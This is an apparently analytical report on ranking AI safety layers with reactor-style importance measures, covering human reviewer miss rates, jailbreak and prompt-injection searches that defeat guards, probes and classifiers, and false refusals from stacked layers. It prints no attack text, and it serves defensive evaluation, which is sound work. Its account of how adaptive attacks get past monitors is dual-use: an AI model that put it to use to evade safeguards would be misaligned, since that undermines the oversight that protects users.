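- Checking the list leaves 30% of the engineer's effort for new ideas.
- The engineer keeps 70% of the findings that the AI did not share.
- A shorter schedule cuts the engineer's ability to 60%.

Multiplying these by 85% means the engineer finds only 8.6% of the hazards the AI missed. Together, the engineer and the AI find 65% + 35% × 8.6%, or 68%, which is worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, the model gives 88%.

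Siddique calls these four factors illustrative and asks for experiments to estimate them. The comparison is also uneven, since the 88% comes from three engineers and the 68% from one. With one engineer in both arrangements, the same formulas give 84% and 68%. Working separately is still much better than reviewing the AI's list, but it no longer beats the engineer alone.

The theory gives an operator good reasons to test whether reviewers do better when they judge an answer before seeing any verdict. But it provides no error rate for a fault tree. The court and pathology studies, which measured people's work, found that AI help improved accuracy overall.

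### Measuring the reviewers' conditional miss rate

The ranking requires the reviewers' miss rate on cases that F has missed. The operator can't calculate this rate from ordinary logs, because nobody knows which of the cleared answers were harmful. Instead, the operator can seed the queue with answers that independent experts have already labelled. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

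The chatbot's operator could prepare 400 harmful answers, half from requests that F catches and half from requests that it misses. The second half should include some that C misses too, because a repaired C would start sending those to the reviewers. The screen would hide the machines' verdicts for a random half of each group. The release button must do nothing for these seeded answers, so that none reaches a user if a reviewer approves it by mistake.

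The results might look like these invented figures, with 100 answers in each cell:

| Seeded harmful answers | Wrongly cleared, verdicts hidden | Wrongly cleared, verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| F catches the request | 17 | 8 |
| F misses the request | 45 | 60 |

The cases that F misses are also harder for people, which raises the reviewers' miss rate from 17% to 45% even with verdicts hidden. Showing the verdicts raises it further, to 60%. Since F misses a tenth of harmful requests, the reviewers' average miss rate with verdicts hidden is 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 45%, or about 20%. A test on all kinds of harmful answers would therefore give the chatbot's original figure, while the reviewers were missing three times that share of the harmful answers in their real queue.

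With this result the operator no longer has to choose a dependence level. Yang and Park's formula gives the degree of dependence directly:

a = (joint failures − earlier failures × N) / (earlier failures × (1 − N)).

Here it is (60 − 100 × 0.2) / (100 × 0.8), or 50%. Hiding the verdicts would lower the leak rate from 7.3% to about 6.2%. Human review would still rank ahead of C, at 45% to C's 31%.

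The top row matters for F's RAW because, if F were switched off, the reviewers would also receive the plainer cases, without a verdict from F. At the rates with verdicts hidden, about 23% of harmful requests would get through, which gives F a RAW of about 3.2. F therefore remains the most important layer to keep working.

With 60 errors in 100 answers, the exact 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, entirely above C's 31%. With 8 errors in 20, it would run from 19% to 64%, so the operator could not tell whether the reviewers or C should come first.

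The operator should also include harmless answers and count how many the reviewers block, since a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every seeded case. Reviewers may also agree with whatever the machine flags. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in notes written by AI medical scribes, gave human raters a list of supposed errors to check, including 13 that its panel of language models had rejected. The raters endorsed all 13.

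Seeding too many harmful answers would distort the result. Adding all 400 to one month's queue would raise the harmful share from 0.7% to 4.5%, and the reviewers might well become more alert. Adding 30 a month would keep the share just below 1%, but the test would take more than a year. A faster test is still useful if the operator treats its miss rate as a probable underestimate. If the operator also spreads the seeded answers across each shift and records the time and queue length for each one, the test would show whether reviewers miss more as they tire.

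## Ranking layers against an attacker who adapts

The tests so far used cases chosen in advance. An attacker can see whether each request gets through and keep searching until one does. A layer's miss rate and rank then depend on who is searching and for how long.

### How a search changes the miss rate

A miss rate on a fixed test set is an average. If the chatbot's input filter (F) misses 10% of harmful requests, it may catch some wordings every time and miss others every time. An attacker who finds a wording that F always misses can reuse it, and for that attacker F's miss rate is 100%.

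An attacker's persistence alone also changes the importance values, as measuring risk per year did. If the chatbot with the shared blind spot has a leak rate of 4.5%, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts to get the same instructions has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance would be 99.6% without F and 88% without the output classifier (C). F's risk achievement worth (RAW) is therefore 5.3 for one request but only 1.7 for the 20 attempts, and C's falls from 2.2 to 1.5. If the attacker discovers the blind spot and sends only requests from it, both values fall to 1, because switching off a layer that already misses all of these requests makes no difference.

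A defence can let through far more attacks in an adaptive test than in a fixed one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an agent defence that let through 2% of attacks on a fixed benchmark but gave essentially no protection once the attacks adapted to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. Some of the defences that did best on the fixed test let through up to 50% of the adaptive attacks, so an operator who ranked them by the fixed test could easily choose badly.

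How long the attacker searches also matters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), one defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and in 3.8% over 277 rounds.

### Three ways to measure shared failures

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "these layers fail together" can mean three things when an attacker is involved, and each needs its own test.

| Quantity | Test | What it tells the operator |
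|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Attack each layer separately and count the harmful goals that the attacker achieves against both | Whether an attacker who can change the prompt reaches the same goals past either layer |
| Shared prompts | Run both layers on identical prompts and count those that both miss | Whether the layers fail on the same input |
| Assembled leak rate | Attack the whole stack as one system | How often the deployed system gives way |

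An operator can't work out any of these from the other two. Even if F and C both fail on the same goal, they may fail on different prompts, and there may be no prompt that gets past the whole chatbot.

An importance ranking needs the leak rate of the assembled stack. To find a layer's RAW, the tester attacks the full stack, then switches that layer off and attacks again, letting the search adapt to the smaller stack. Ranking seven layers this way takes eight separate attacks, one on the full stack and one with each layer switched off. Shared-prompt counts, such as those from Yang's data, are enough when nobody is adapting to the layers.

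### Seven layers tested one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They chose it because its safety training is weak, so attacks succeed often enough to compare the layers. They used an automated search to look for prompts that would achieve each of 100 harmful goals, and they gave the search the identity of the layer it was attacking. They ran every search three times from different random starting points, for 300 attempts per layer.

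| Only layer in use | How it works | Attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model alone | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model | A separate language model checks the prompt and the answer | 3% | 26% |
| Perturbation aggregator | The model answers several altered copies of the prompt, and the majority decides | 65% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
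| Middle-layer probe | A small classifier reads activations from the middle of the model | 73% | 26% |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks unusual strings of characters | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | A small classifier reads activations from near the model's input | 75% | 15% |
| Refusal prompt | A standing instruction encourages the model to refuse | 75% | 39% |

Only the guard made a large difference. The aggregator helped a little, and the results for the other five were within the margin of error of the result with no layer.

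A fixed test would have made the middle-layer probe and the likelihood filter look more effective. The probe blocked 89% of the harmful prompts in their original wording, not far below the guard's 98%, but none of the prompts that the search produced. The filter blocked every prompt from an older kind of attack but none from this search.

Most of the success rates come from an automated grader. When one author relabelled the hardest responses without seeing the grader's labels, the rates rose by at most six percentage points, far too little to affect the guard's lead.

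### What the correlations show

To see whether the layers shared vulnerable goals, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated phi for all 21 pairs. The 15 pairs without the guard had values between 0.49 and 0.65. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search twice against the model with no layers, its successes in the two runs correlated at 0.62 on average. Five pairs exceeded that average by at most 0.026, which is less than the spread of up to 0.094 among the three estimates behind it. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two layers share more vulnerable goals than two runs of the same attack do.

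The layers are still far from independent, in large part because some goals are easier to achieve than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often attacks on each goal succeeded against the bare model, the average phi among those 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect of hard cases. The drop was only 34% on the second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. Attacks on that model succeeded so rarely that the correlation between two runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too unstable to use as a baseline.

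The shared-prompt test shows how phi can be misleading. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every layer on the 800 prompts that the searches had produced. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so both just passed on the model's own answers. This gave the pair a phi of 1, which would normally suggest a complete shared blind spot. Two more layers blocked 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard blocked 786.

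### The guard's importance in the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the assembled stack, with and without the guard. For comparison, they calculated the share of goals that the search had achieved against every layer when it attacked the layers one at a time. An operator who had never attacked the whole stack might use that share to predict how often attacks on it would succeed.

| Stack | Predicted leak rate | Measured leak rate | Best single layer |
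|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Vicuna, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Llama-2, all seven layers | 0.3% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2, without the guard | 1% | 6% | 5% |

On Vicuna, the attack succeeded in 172 of 300 attempts (57%) without the guard and 7 of 300 with it, so the guard's RAW is about 25. The 95% interval for the full stack's leak rate runs from 0.01 to 0.04, so the RAW could be from about 14 to 57 even if the 57% leak rate without the guard were exact. The uncertainty is probably greater because the 300 attempts cover the same 100 goals three times.

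The other six layers mattered very little as a group. The guard alone let through 9 attacks and the full stack let through 7, which gives the six a combined RAW of 1.3. That difference could easily be chance. Their individual RAW values are unknown because the study did not include attacks on the full stack with just one of them removed.

On Llama-2, the attack succeeded 19 times without the guard and in none of 300 attempts with it. The guard's RAW there is at least 6 if we take the upper 95% limit for the success rate with the guard.

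The stacks without the guard leaked more than predicted on both models. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but randomness in the search may explain much of it. A goal counts toward the predicted leak rate only if every separate search achieved it. Even two searches against the bare model, each succeeding on 74% of goals and with a phi of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on only about 67%. That seven-point drop is close to the gaps of seven to nine points that the study found for pairs of layers. Whatever the cause, an operator who combines results from separate attacks is likely to underestimate the leak rate.

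### The second attack

The guard's RAW of 25 depends heavily on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked each layer with a second search, in which a language model read the replies and rewrote its prompts. This search tried about 24 prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the first, and did much worse against most layers. But against the guard it succeeded in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first search.

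Their counts are enough to calculate each layer's RAW when that layer is the model's only one. The last column covers an attacker who tries both searches and succeeds if either works.

| Only layer in use | Successes in 300, first search | Second search | Either search | RAW, first | RAW, second | RAW, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 222 | 67 | 228 | | | |
| Guard model | 9 | 58 | 64 | 25 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
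| Perturbation aggregator | 194 | 56 | 207 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Refusal prompt | 225 | 22 | 227 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The other four layers have values between 0.9 and 1.1 in every column. Under the second search, the refusal prompt ranks first and the guard has almost no effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the guard is still useful because 81% of those attempts failed against it, but 78% also failed against the bare model. Against an attacker who uses both methods, the guard ranks first again, with a RAW of 3.6.

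A longer second search could change these values, because it would probably succeed more often with or without the guard. The study also did not run the second search on the assembled stack, so nobody knows how far the guard's RAW would fall there. An operator should treat 25 as the result for one attack on one stack.

### False refusals in the assembled stack

Separate tests also underestimated how often the stack would refuse harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven layers individually on 100 harmless prompts, and at least one layer caused a refusal on 60 of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the separate tests predicted a 90% refusal rate, but the stack refused 398, or 99.5%.

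Random variation in the search can't explain this gap, because the harmless prompts involved no search and the first result was the same in all three runs. Some layers change what others receive. The refusal prompt alters the model's instructions and the aggregator alters the user's prompt, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

If the layers had refused independently, at least one would have refused 81% of the prompts in the first set. The figure was 60% because they often refused the same prompts. That overlap would have meant fewer refusals for ordinary users, but the extra refusals after assembly more than cancelled the benefit. Removing the guard lowered the stack's refusal rate only from 83% to 82%.

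### Results on current models

Vicuna and Llama-2 are small models from 2023, and Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only single-message attacks on one stack, with the layers in one order. Their method also gives little information about a layer that almost never fails. Some 2026 studies have tested newer models against adaptive attacks, but they usually tested one added safeguard and did not rank all the layers.

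Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads while it works. For coding and computer use, Anthropic added probes that inspect this material. For browser use, it added "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table uses the results with extended thinking. An attacker had 200 attempts at each coding or computer-use scenario and 10 at each browser scenario.

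| Setting | Success per attempt, without and with the safeguard | RAW per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with | RAW per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56%, 0.18% | 3.1 | 13 and 4 of 40 | 3.3 |
| Computer use | 0.54%, 0.25% | 2.2 | 1 and 1 of 14 | 1 |
| Browser | 3.70%, 0% | at least 16 | 11 and 0 of 129 | at least 3.7 |

In computer use, the probes halved the number of successful attempts, but all the successes came from one scenario, which the attacker still broke with the probes on. The probes therefore help against an attacker with one try but, in this small test, not against one with 200. In the browser, the limit of 3.7 is safer to rely on than 16, because ten attempts at one scenario are unlikely to be independent.

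The coding figures may be too favourable, since the attacker trained on earlier models, not Opus 5. Anthropic says the two parts of auto mode "fail independently" because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. It publishes no separate results for them, so outsiders cannot check the claim or rank the two parts.

The effect of repeated attempts is clearer in an older model. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards have a RAW of 1.4. If the attempts had been independent, success without safeguards would have been almost certain after 25 attempts, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others.

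*PIPES* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a proposed layer that takes account of where an agent's information comes from. Adding the layer lowered the average attack success rate on Gemma 4 31B from 84.7% to 2.3%, a RAW of about 37, even though the attacker adapted to each defence. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate fell from 21.6% to 1.1%, a RAW of about 20, but some of those attacks were fixed ones developed against Gemma.

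Layers that control what a system can do may also resist adaptive attacks better than layers that judge text. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a text-based defence together with a rule-enforced boundary on which actions an agent is authorised to take. Adaptive attacks weakened the text defence modestly, but all 12 attempts to authorise an action failed. Twelve attempts are few, though a formal proof also supports the boundary. Yang's rule layer may not have this advantage, because it looks for patterns in the text of a command, which an attacker might be able to reword.

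In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses*, output filtering alone prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions. The result may not apply to the chatbot, because an operator knows exactly which secret to filter out, but a laboratory protocol can be written in countless ways.

### Running the ranking under attack

An operator should make a separate ranking for each threat. In the invented example by Darapaneni and colleagues, the model and both text classifiers stop none of the attempts to retrieve documents without permission. Access control on the documents lets through only 2%, so it has a RAW of 50 against that threat, but it would not stop a direct request for pathogen instructions. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that the same model can be much harder to break in one area of harm than in another.

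Each ranking also needs a fixed attack budget. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. If an attacker with unlimited time beats the stack with or without C, C's RAW is 1, however much work C adds. The operator can instead compare how long the attack takes with and without C. For example, if experts took 40 hours to break the full stack and 10 hours to break it without C, C would make the attack take four times as long.

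For the chatbot, the operator would attack the full stack, then repeat the attack with F, C and human review (H) switched off in turn. Each search should have the same budget and include the prompts that worked in the others. Otherwise, a smaller stack may look safer just because the search against it found weaker prompts. This happened in the Llama-2 tests, where attacks succeeded 15% of the time against the bare model and 50% of the time against the model with the perturbation aggregator. Those rates would give the aggregator a RAW of 0.3, as if it more than tripled the risk, but most of the apparent harm came from better prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed took the prompts found against the aggregator in one of the runs and tried them on the bare model, 42% worked, compared with 53% behind the aggregator.

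The operator should also run the model with no safety layers on every prompt. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly check blocked only 295, many of which would have succeeded. Without the results from the bare model, an operator would probably rank the probe above the token-anomaly check by mistake.

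After any change to a layer or to the model, the operator needs to run the attacks again, because the search may find a different route. Retrying old successful prompts is an easy first check, but a stack that blocks them all may still fail against new ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses only fixed attacks for its proposed minimum standard and notes that they tend to stop distinguishing among the most robust systems. Adaptive searches can still find weaknesses in those systems, but they take far more resources because each one has to interact repeatedly with the live target.

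## Deciding what to improve, add or remove

Each importance measure gives the effect of one kind of change, so an operator should decide which change it is considering before choosing a measure. For example, if the chatbot's human reviewers (H) approve everything, the effect on the leak rate is the opposite of removing them from the stack.

### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | What to calculate |
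|---|---|
| Improve a layer | Fractional contribution (FC), counting only the errors that the planned fix can reach |
| Guard a layer against outage or tampering | Risk achievement worth (RAW), found by switching the layer off |
| Add a layer | The present leaks that the new layer would catch |
| Retire a layer | The rise in the leak rate without it |

The chatbot receives about 1,000 harmful requests a month. The input filter (F) and the output classifier (C) share a blind spot, a language that neither can process. The reviewers see the machines' verdicts and wrongly clear 60% of the harmful answers sent to them. As a result, 73 of the 1,000 requests leak.

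C's FC is 0.17 if the planned fix trains it on the missing language. If the fix is more training on the kinds of request C already handles, it can't correct the blind spot, and the FC for the errors it can correct is below 0.01.

The operator can use RAW to estimate how many leaks an outage would add. F's RAW of 3.2 means that about 231 requests a month would leak without it, so each day without F adds about five leaks. A day on which C flags nothing adds about one. With an estimate of how often each layer breaks down, the operator can work out how many leaks a standby would prevent. Tampering can do more damage than an ordinary outage, because a saboteur can time a burst of harmful requests for when the layer is down.

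To choose a new layer, the operator should run each candidate on the 73 requests that currently leak. Suppose one filter catches 90% of all harmful requests but only 8 of those 73, and another catches 30% of all harmful requests and 40 of the 73. The second is the better addition, although it looks much worse when tested alone. Yang's pack of cloud-security rules failed this check because it caught none of the leaking actions.

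Removing a layer requires more caution. In Yang's study, removing one Claude judge from the panel of four added no leaks in 560 cases. That result is still compatible with an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points in the leak rate, which was 3.4%.

### Dividing by cost and by false refusals

The operator can compare the gains from different projects only after dividing each gain by the project's cost and by the false refusals it causes. In this table, the figures for leaks prevented follow from the chatbot's miss rates, but the costs and most of the false refusal figures are invented.

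| Change | Leaks prevented a month | Monthly cost | Added false refusals a month | Leaks prevented per $1,000 | Leaks prevented per 1,000 false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach F the missing language | 27.8 | $4,000 | 1,000 | 7 | 28 |
| Teach C the missing language | 11.8 | $4,000 | 100 | 3 | 118 |
| Hide the machines' verdicts from H | 10.3 | $1,000 | 500 | 10 | 21 |
| Train C on familiar kinds of request | 0.3 | $2,000 | 50 | 0.1 | 6 |
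| Let C block without review | 41.1 | saves $10,000 | 10,000 | saves money | 4 |

Teaching F adds more false refusals than teaching C because nobody reviews what F blocks. Letting C block without review prevents the most leaks and saves money, but it adds about 243 false refusals for each leak prevented. An operator might accept that many for pathogen instructions but not for a milder harm. Importance measures can't determine how many false refusals are acceptable to prevent one leak, so the operator has to decide. An operator with a limit of 50 would teach F the language and hide the verdicts, but keep the reviewers.

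The operator should recalculate after each change. For example, once F can read the missing language, adding that language to C prevents less than one leak a month instead of 11.8. The operator should measure false refusals on the assembled stack, since Alotaibi and Ahmed found that testing the layers separately underestimates them.

### How often the order holds

A different set of test cases might have produced a different ranking. To check, the operator can draw a new set of the same size at random from the original cases, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all. The operator then recalculates the ranks, repeats this several thousand times and reports how often each order occurs. If the test set contains many variants of one attack, the operator should draw them as a group.

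All the RAW values in a stack are divided by the same current leak rate, so their ranking depends only on how many cases leak without each layer. The ranking can therefore be reliable even when the values are uncertain. In Yang's five-layer stack, when referrals count as misses, removing the rule layer adds 17 leaks, while removing any one judge adds at most 2. The rule layer would stay first in more than 99.9% of resamples, although its RAW could be anywhere from 3 to 77.

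If reviewers catch every referral, removing the rule layer adds 3 leaks and removing the most valuable judge adds 2. The rule layer would then rank higher in about 59% of resamples, tie in 17% and rank lower in the rest, so an operator should report no clear order between the two. In about one resample in seven, no case gets past all five layers, which makes every RAW infinite, so it is better to compare the numbers of leaks.

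Resampling can't correct a wrong estimate of shared failures, so the operator should vary that estimate separately. With reviewers who wrongly clear 60% of harmful answers, human review ranks above C on FC however large the blind spot is, because C misses only 5% of requests in total. If hiding the verdicts cuts that rate to 45%, C ranks above human review once the blind spot covers about 4.5% of harmful requests.

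The mix of routes by which harmful requests arrive can also change the order. Suppose some arrive in uploaded files, which F doesn't read, and 23% of those leak. The operator can extend F to cover either the missing language or files, but not both.

| Share of harmful requests in files | Leaks prevented by teaching F the language | Leaks prevented by extending F to files |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.4 | 7.9 |
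| 15% | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 30% | 19.5 | 47.4 |

An operator who can't estimate the share may prefer to limit its regret, meaning the gap between what its choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. If the share could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the regret could be as high as 27.9 leaks a month for the language project and 18.5 for the file project. Extending F to files is therefore the safer choice, even if a share of 5% is more likely than 30%.

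Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024) discuss regret in connection with cyberattacks on nuclear plants in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin*. They argue that nobody can credibly estimate how likely an attack is, and favour asking how difficult it would be. An attacker has little reason to choose a path if another is easier and does as much harm. For the chatbot, this is a further reason to extend F to files, since attackers who notice the gap will use it more. Youngblood and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a working measure of difficulty.

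### Why uncertain inputs make RAW and FC uncertain

RAW and FC are ratios, and the miss rates affect both the numerator and the denominator. If the estimate of F's miss rate is wrong, the present leak rate is also wrong, and that rate is the denominator of both measures for every layer.

The problem is worse when two layers share an unknown. Suppose that two filters run on the same model and that either can block a request. The vendor may have installed a good version, with which each filter misses 5%, or a bad one, with which each misses 15%. The two possibilities are equally likely, and for a given version the filters' misses are independent. There are three ways to calculate a filter's RAW:

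| Method | Calculation | RAW |
|---|---|---|
| Use the average miss rate | 1 / 10% | 10 |
| Calculate RAW for each version, then average | (20 + 6.7) / 2 | 13.3 |
| Average the leak rates first, then divide | 10% / 1.25% | 8 |

The average leak rate is 1.25% rather than 1% because both filters perform badly at the same time. The third method suits an operator who wants to know how much the expected number of leaks would rise.

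Borgonovo and Smith, in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, recommend that third method. They applied it to a model of a NASA lunar mission with 872 possible failure events. When they treated the uncertainties as unrelated, the results matched ordinary RAW. When they allowed for shared uncertainties, one event's RAW rose from 10.6 to 15.9, and 322 of the 342 events in the middle of the ranking changed places. The 51 events that could each end the mission alone stayed tied for first. Rankings may therefore be much more reliable at the top than in the middle, though this distinction is less useful when there are only three layers to rank.

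The second method also has support. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Plans for Developing Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999) describes it as more rigorous than the first, which was standard practice, but also describes the first as usually reasonable unless the uncertainties are very large. A reviewer should therefore ask which method produced a published RAW.

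### What reactor regulators learned about cut-offs

In December 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to evaluate the measures that plants were using to decide which equipment needed special quality controls. In its February 2000 reply, the committee quoted the scheme whose limits include a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.1, or one above 0.005 together with a RAW above 2. Other plants used different numbers, and some gave more weight to one measure than the other. The committee objected that such limits had no known relation to total risk and that ranking single items overlooks groups. It also warned that the results depend heavily on what the risk model includes.

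In a letter of October 1999, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had already illustrated two of these problems. In its example, an accident begins once in 100 years and a protection system fails 1% of the time, so the reactor core suffers damage once in 10,000 years. The system has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1 and a RAW of 100. Adding more protection systems would make the plant much safer but leave both values unchanged. If the analyst instead added earthquakes that damage the core once in 1,000 years to the analysis, the values would fall to 0.09 and 10, although the protection system itself hadn't changed. An AI operator would see a similar drop in F's values after adding a route that F doesn't cover.

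The cut-offs do not distinguish between the layers in a three-layer stack with miss rates of 5% to 20%. If any layer can block on its own, every layer has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, so all three count as highly significant. The scheme's designers had in mind systems with thousands of components, where one that plays a part in 0.5% of the risk stands out. In a stack of three, a layer would fall below that level only if it played a part in fewer than one leak in 200.

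A cut-off on RAW alone can do worse. None of the four judges in Yang's five-layer stack has a RAW above 2, so an operator who kept only the layers above that limit would drop all four, and leaks would rise from 2 to more than 70.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2004), a draft of the industry procedure, keeps numerical cut-offs but adds checks that an AI operator could copy. Analysts rank equipment separately for fires, earthquakes and other hazards, so that one large risk does not hide the rest. If a pessimistic estimate of flooding dominates the total, they repeat the ranking without it. They also rerun the model with human error rates at the high and low ends of their ranges. An expert panel can raise a component's rating but cannot lower it if the risk analysis found the component significant.

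### Comparing leak rates and looking for success paths

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred to compare the total risk under each option, and to use importance measures only where analysts couldn't calculate that risk, as with extra quality controls whose effect on failure rates nobody had measured.

An AI operator can usually compare projects directly. With every layer's verdict on record, it can recalculate the leak rate for almost any arrangement of the existing layers, and it can run a trial version of a new layer on the same cases. Importance measures still help to narrow a long list of projects, or when the operator doesn't yet know what a project will achieve. For example, the reviewers' FC of 0.57 sets an upper limit on what a new training course for them could achieve.

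The committee noted that some plants used Top Event Prevention Analysis instead of importance measures. It is a method for finding success paths, which are combinations of equipment that prevent the accident if they work. The committee agreed that it might have desirable "defense-in-depth characteristics", meaning several lines of protection.

The analyst starts from the minimal cut sets and chooses how many failures in each one the plant must guard against. This produces a list of prevention sets, each containing just enough equipment to meet that standard. The chatbot has three cut sets: the shared blind spot alone, separate errors by F and C, and a separate error by F with a wrong clearance by H. To guard against one failure in each, the operator must address the blind spot, as well as either F's separate errors or the errors of both C and H. The operator can't currently guard against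 two failures in each, because the blind spot is a cut set with only one member. Meeting that standard would require adding a layer that can stop requests in the missing language.

In *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, Blanchard and Youngblood compared prevention analysis with importance measures for identifying which equipment inside a reactor's containment building had to withstand the heat, pressure and steam of an accident. Cut-offs on the importance measures selected 13 of about 50 groups of components, and prevention analysis selected 17. They then assumed that the selected equipment would survive and everything else would fail.

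| Equipment that survives | Core damage per 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| Everything, as in the original model | 2.4 |
| The 13 groups chosen by cut-offs | 18 |
| The 17 groups chosen by prevention analysis | 2.5 |

The comparison somewhat favours prevention analysis, which protected four more groups. Blanchard and Youngblood say that a lower cut-off might have been necessary to keep the risk near its original level. Their simpler example is an air supply with three compressors and a nitrogen backup. No single compressor passes the cut-offs, because the others can replace it, yet the air system needs at least one. They conclude that a component below the cut-offs may still be important.

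For an AI stack, success paths are better for finding gaps than for setting priorities. The method assumes that a guarded component will rarely fail. That is reasonable for well-maintained reactor equipment, but two independent AI safety layers that each miss 20% of harmful requests would still let 4% through. The method can also produce too many prevention sets to choose from. In the containment study, it produced more than 180,000.

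### Many weak layers or one strong one

Suppose an operator with a fixed budget can buy either one strong layer that misses 1% of harmful requests or three weak ones that each miss 20%. If the three fail independently, together they let through 0.8%, slightly less than the strong layer. If 2% of harmful requests defeat all three for a shared reason, they let through 2.6%. Adding more layers with the same blind spot could not bring the leak rate below 2%, and an attacker who found the blind spot would get past all of them.

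Weak layers also add false refusals. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, the guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of harmless prompts, while the other six layers together let through 57% and refused 82%. Choosing those six for depth instead of the guard model would have made the system less safe and less useful.

But even a strong layer can have a weakness, and a different attack got past the same guard 19% of the time. Weak layers can also catch what strong ones miss, as Yang's crude list of forbidden patterns did. It therefore makes sense to start with the strongest layer available and add weak ones only if they catch what currently gets through without causing too many false refusals.

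### What to ask for beside a ranking in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Youngblood (1998) warns in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases* that importance measures are hard to interpret when used to classify components, and offers prevention analysis as an alternative. A ranking alone also can't show that a system is safe, because it contains only ratios. Two stacks can have the same FC and RAW values even if one leaks ten times as much as the other.

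The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted the experts who classified equipment to see sensitivity tests, the results of other methods and the effect on total risk. Applied to an AI deployment, this means that a reviewer should ask for:

- the leak rate of the assembled stack, with and without each layer, including the number of test cases and the 95% intervals
- the routes and minimal cut sets in the model, and a list of what it leaves out
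- the definitions of a "failed" and a "perfect" layer, and the rule for counting referrals to a human
- how often each order held in resamples, and whether it changed with other estimates of shared failures, reviewer errors and the mix of routes
- the results under adaptive attack, with the time or number of attempts the attackers had
- the reason for each low rank, such as a reliable backup or a harm that the layer was never meant to stop

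The reviewer should also ask who has tried to prove the ranking wrong. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers from outside the company, because developers tend to overlook flaws in their own systems. They would prioritize doubts by how much each could weaken the argument, how likely it is to be correct and how much work it would take to resolve. The chatbot's operator should measure what share of harmful requests arrive in files before refining any layer's miss rate, because the measurement is quick and could change the priorities. If the share is above 15%, extending F to files would come before extending it to another language.
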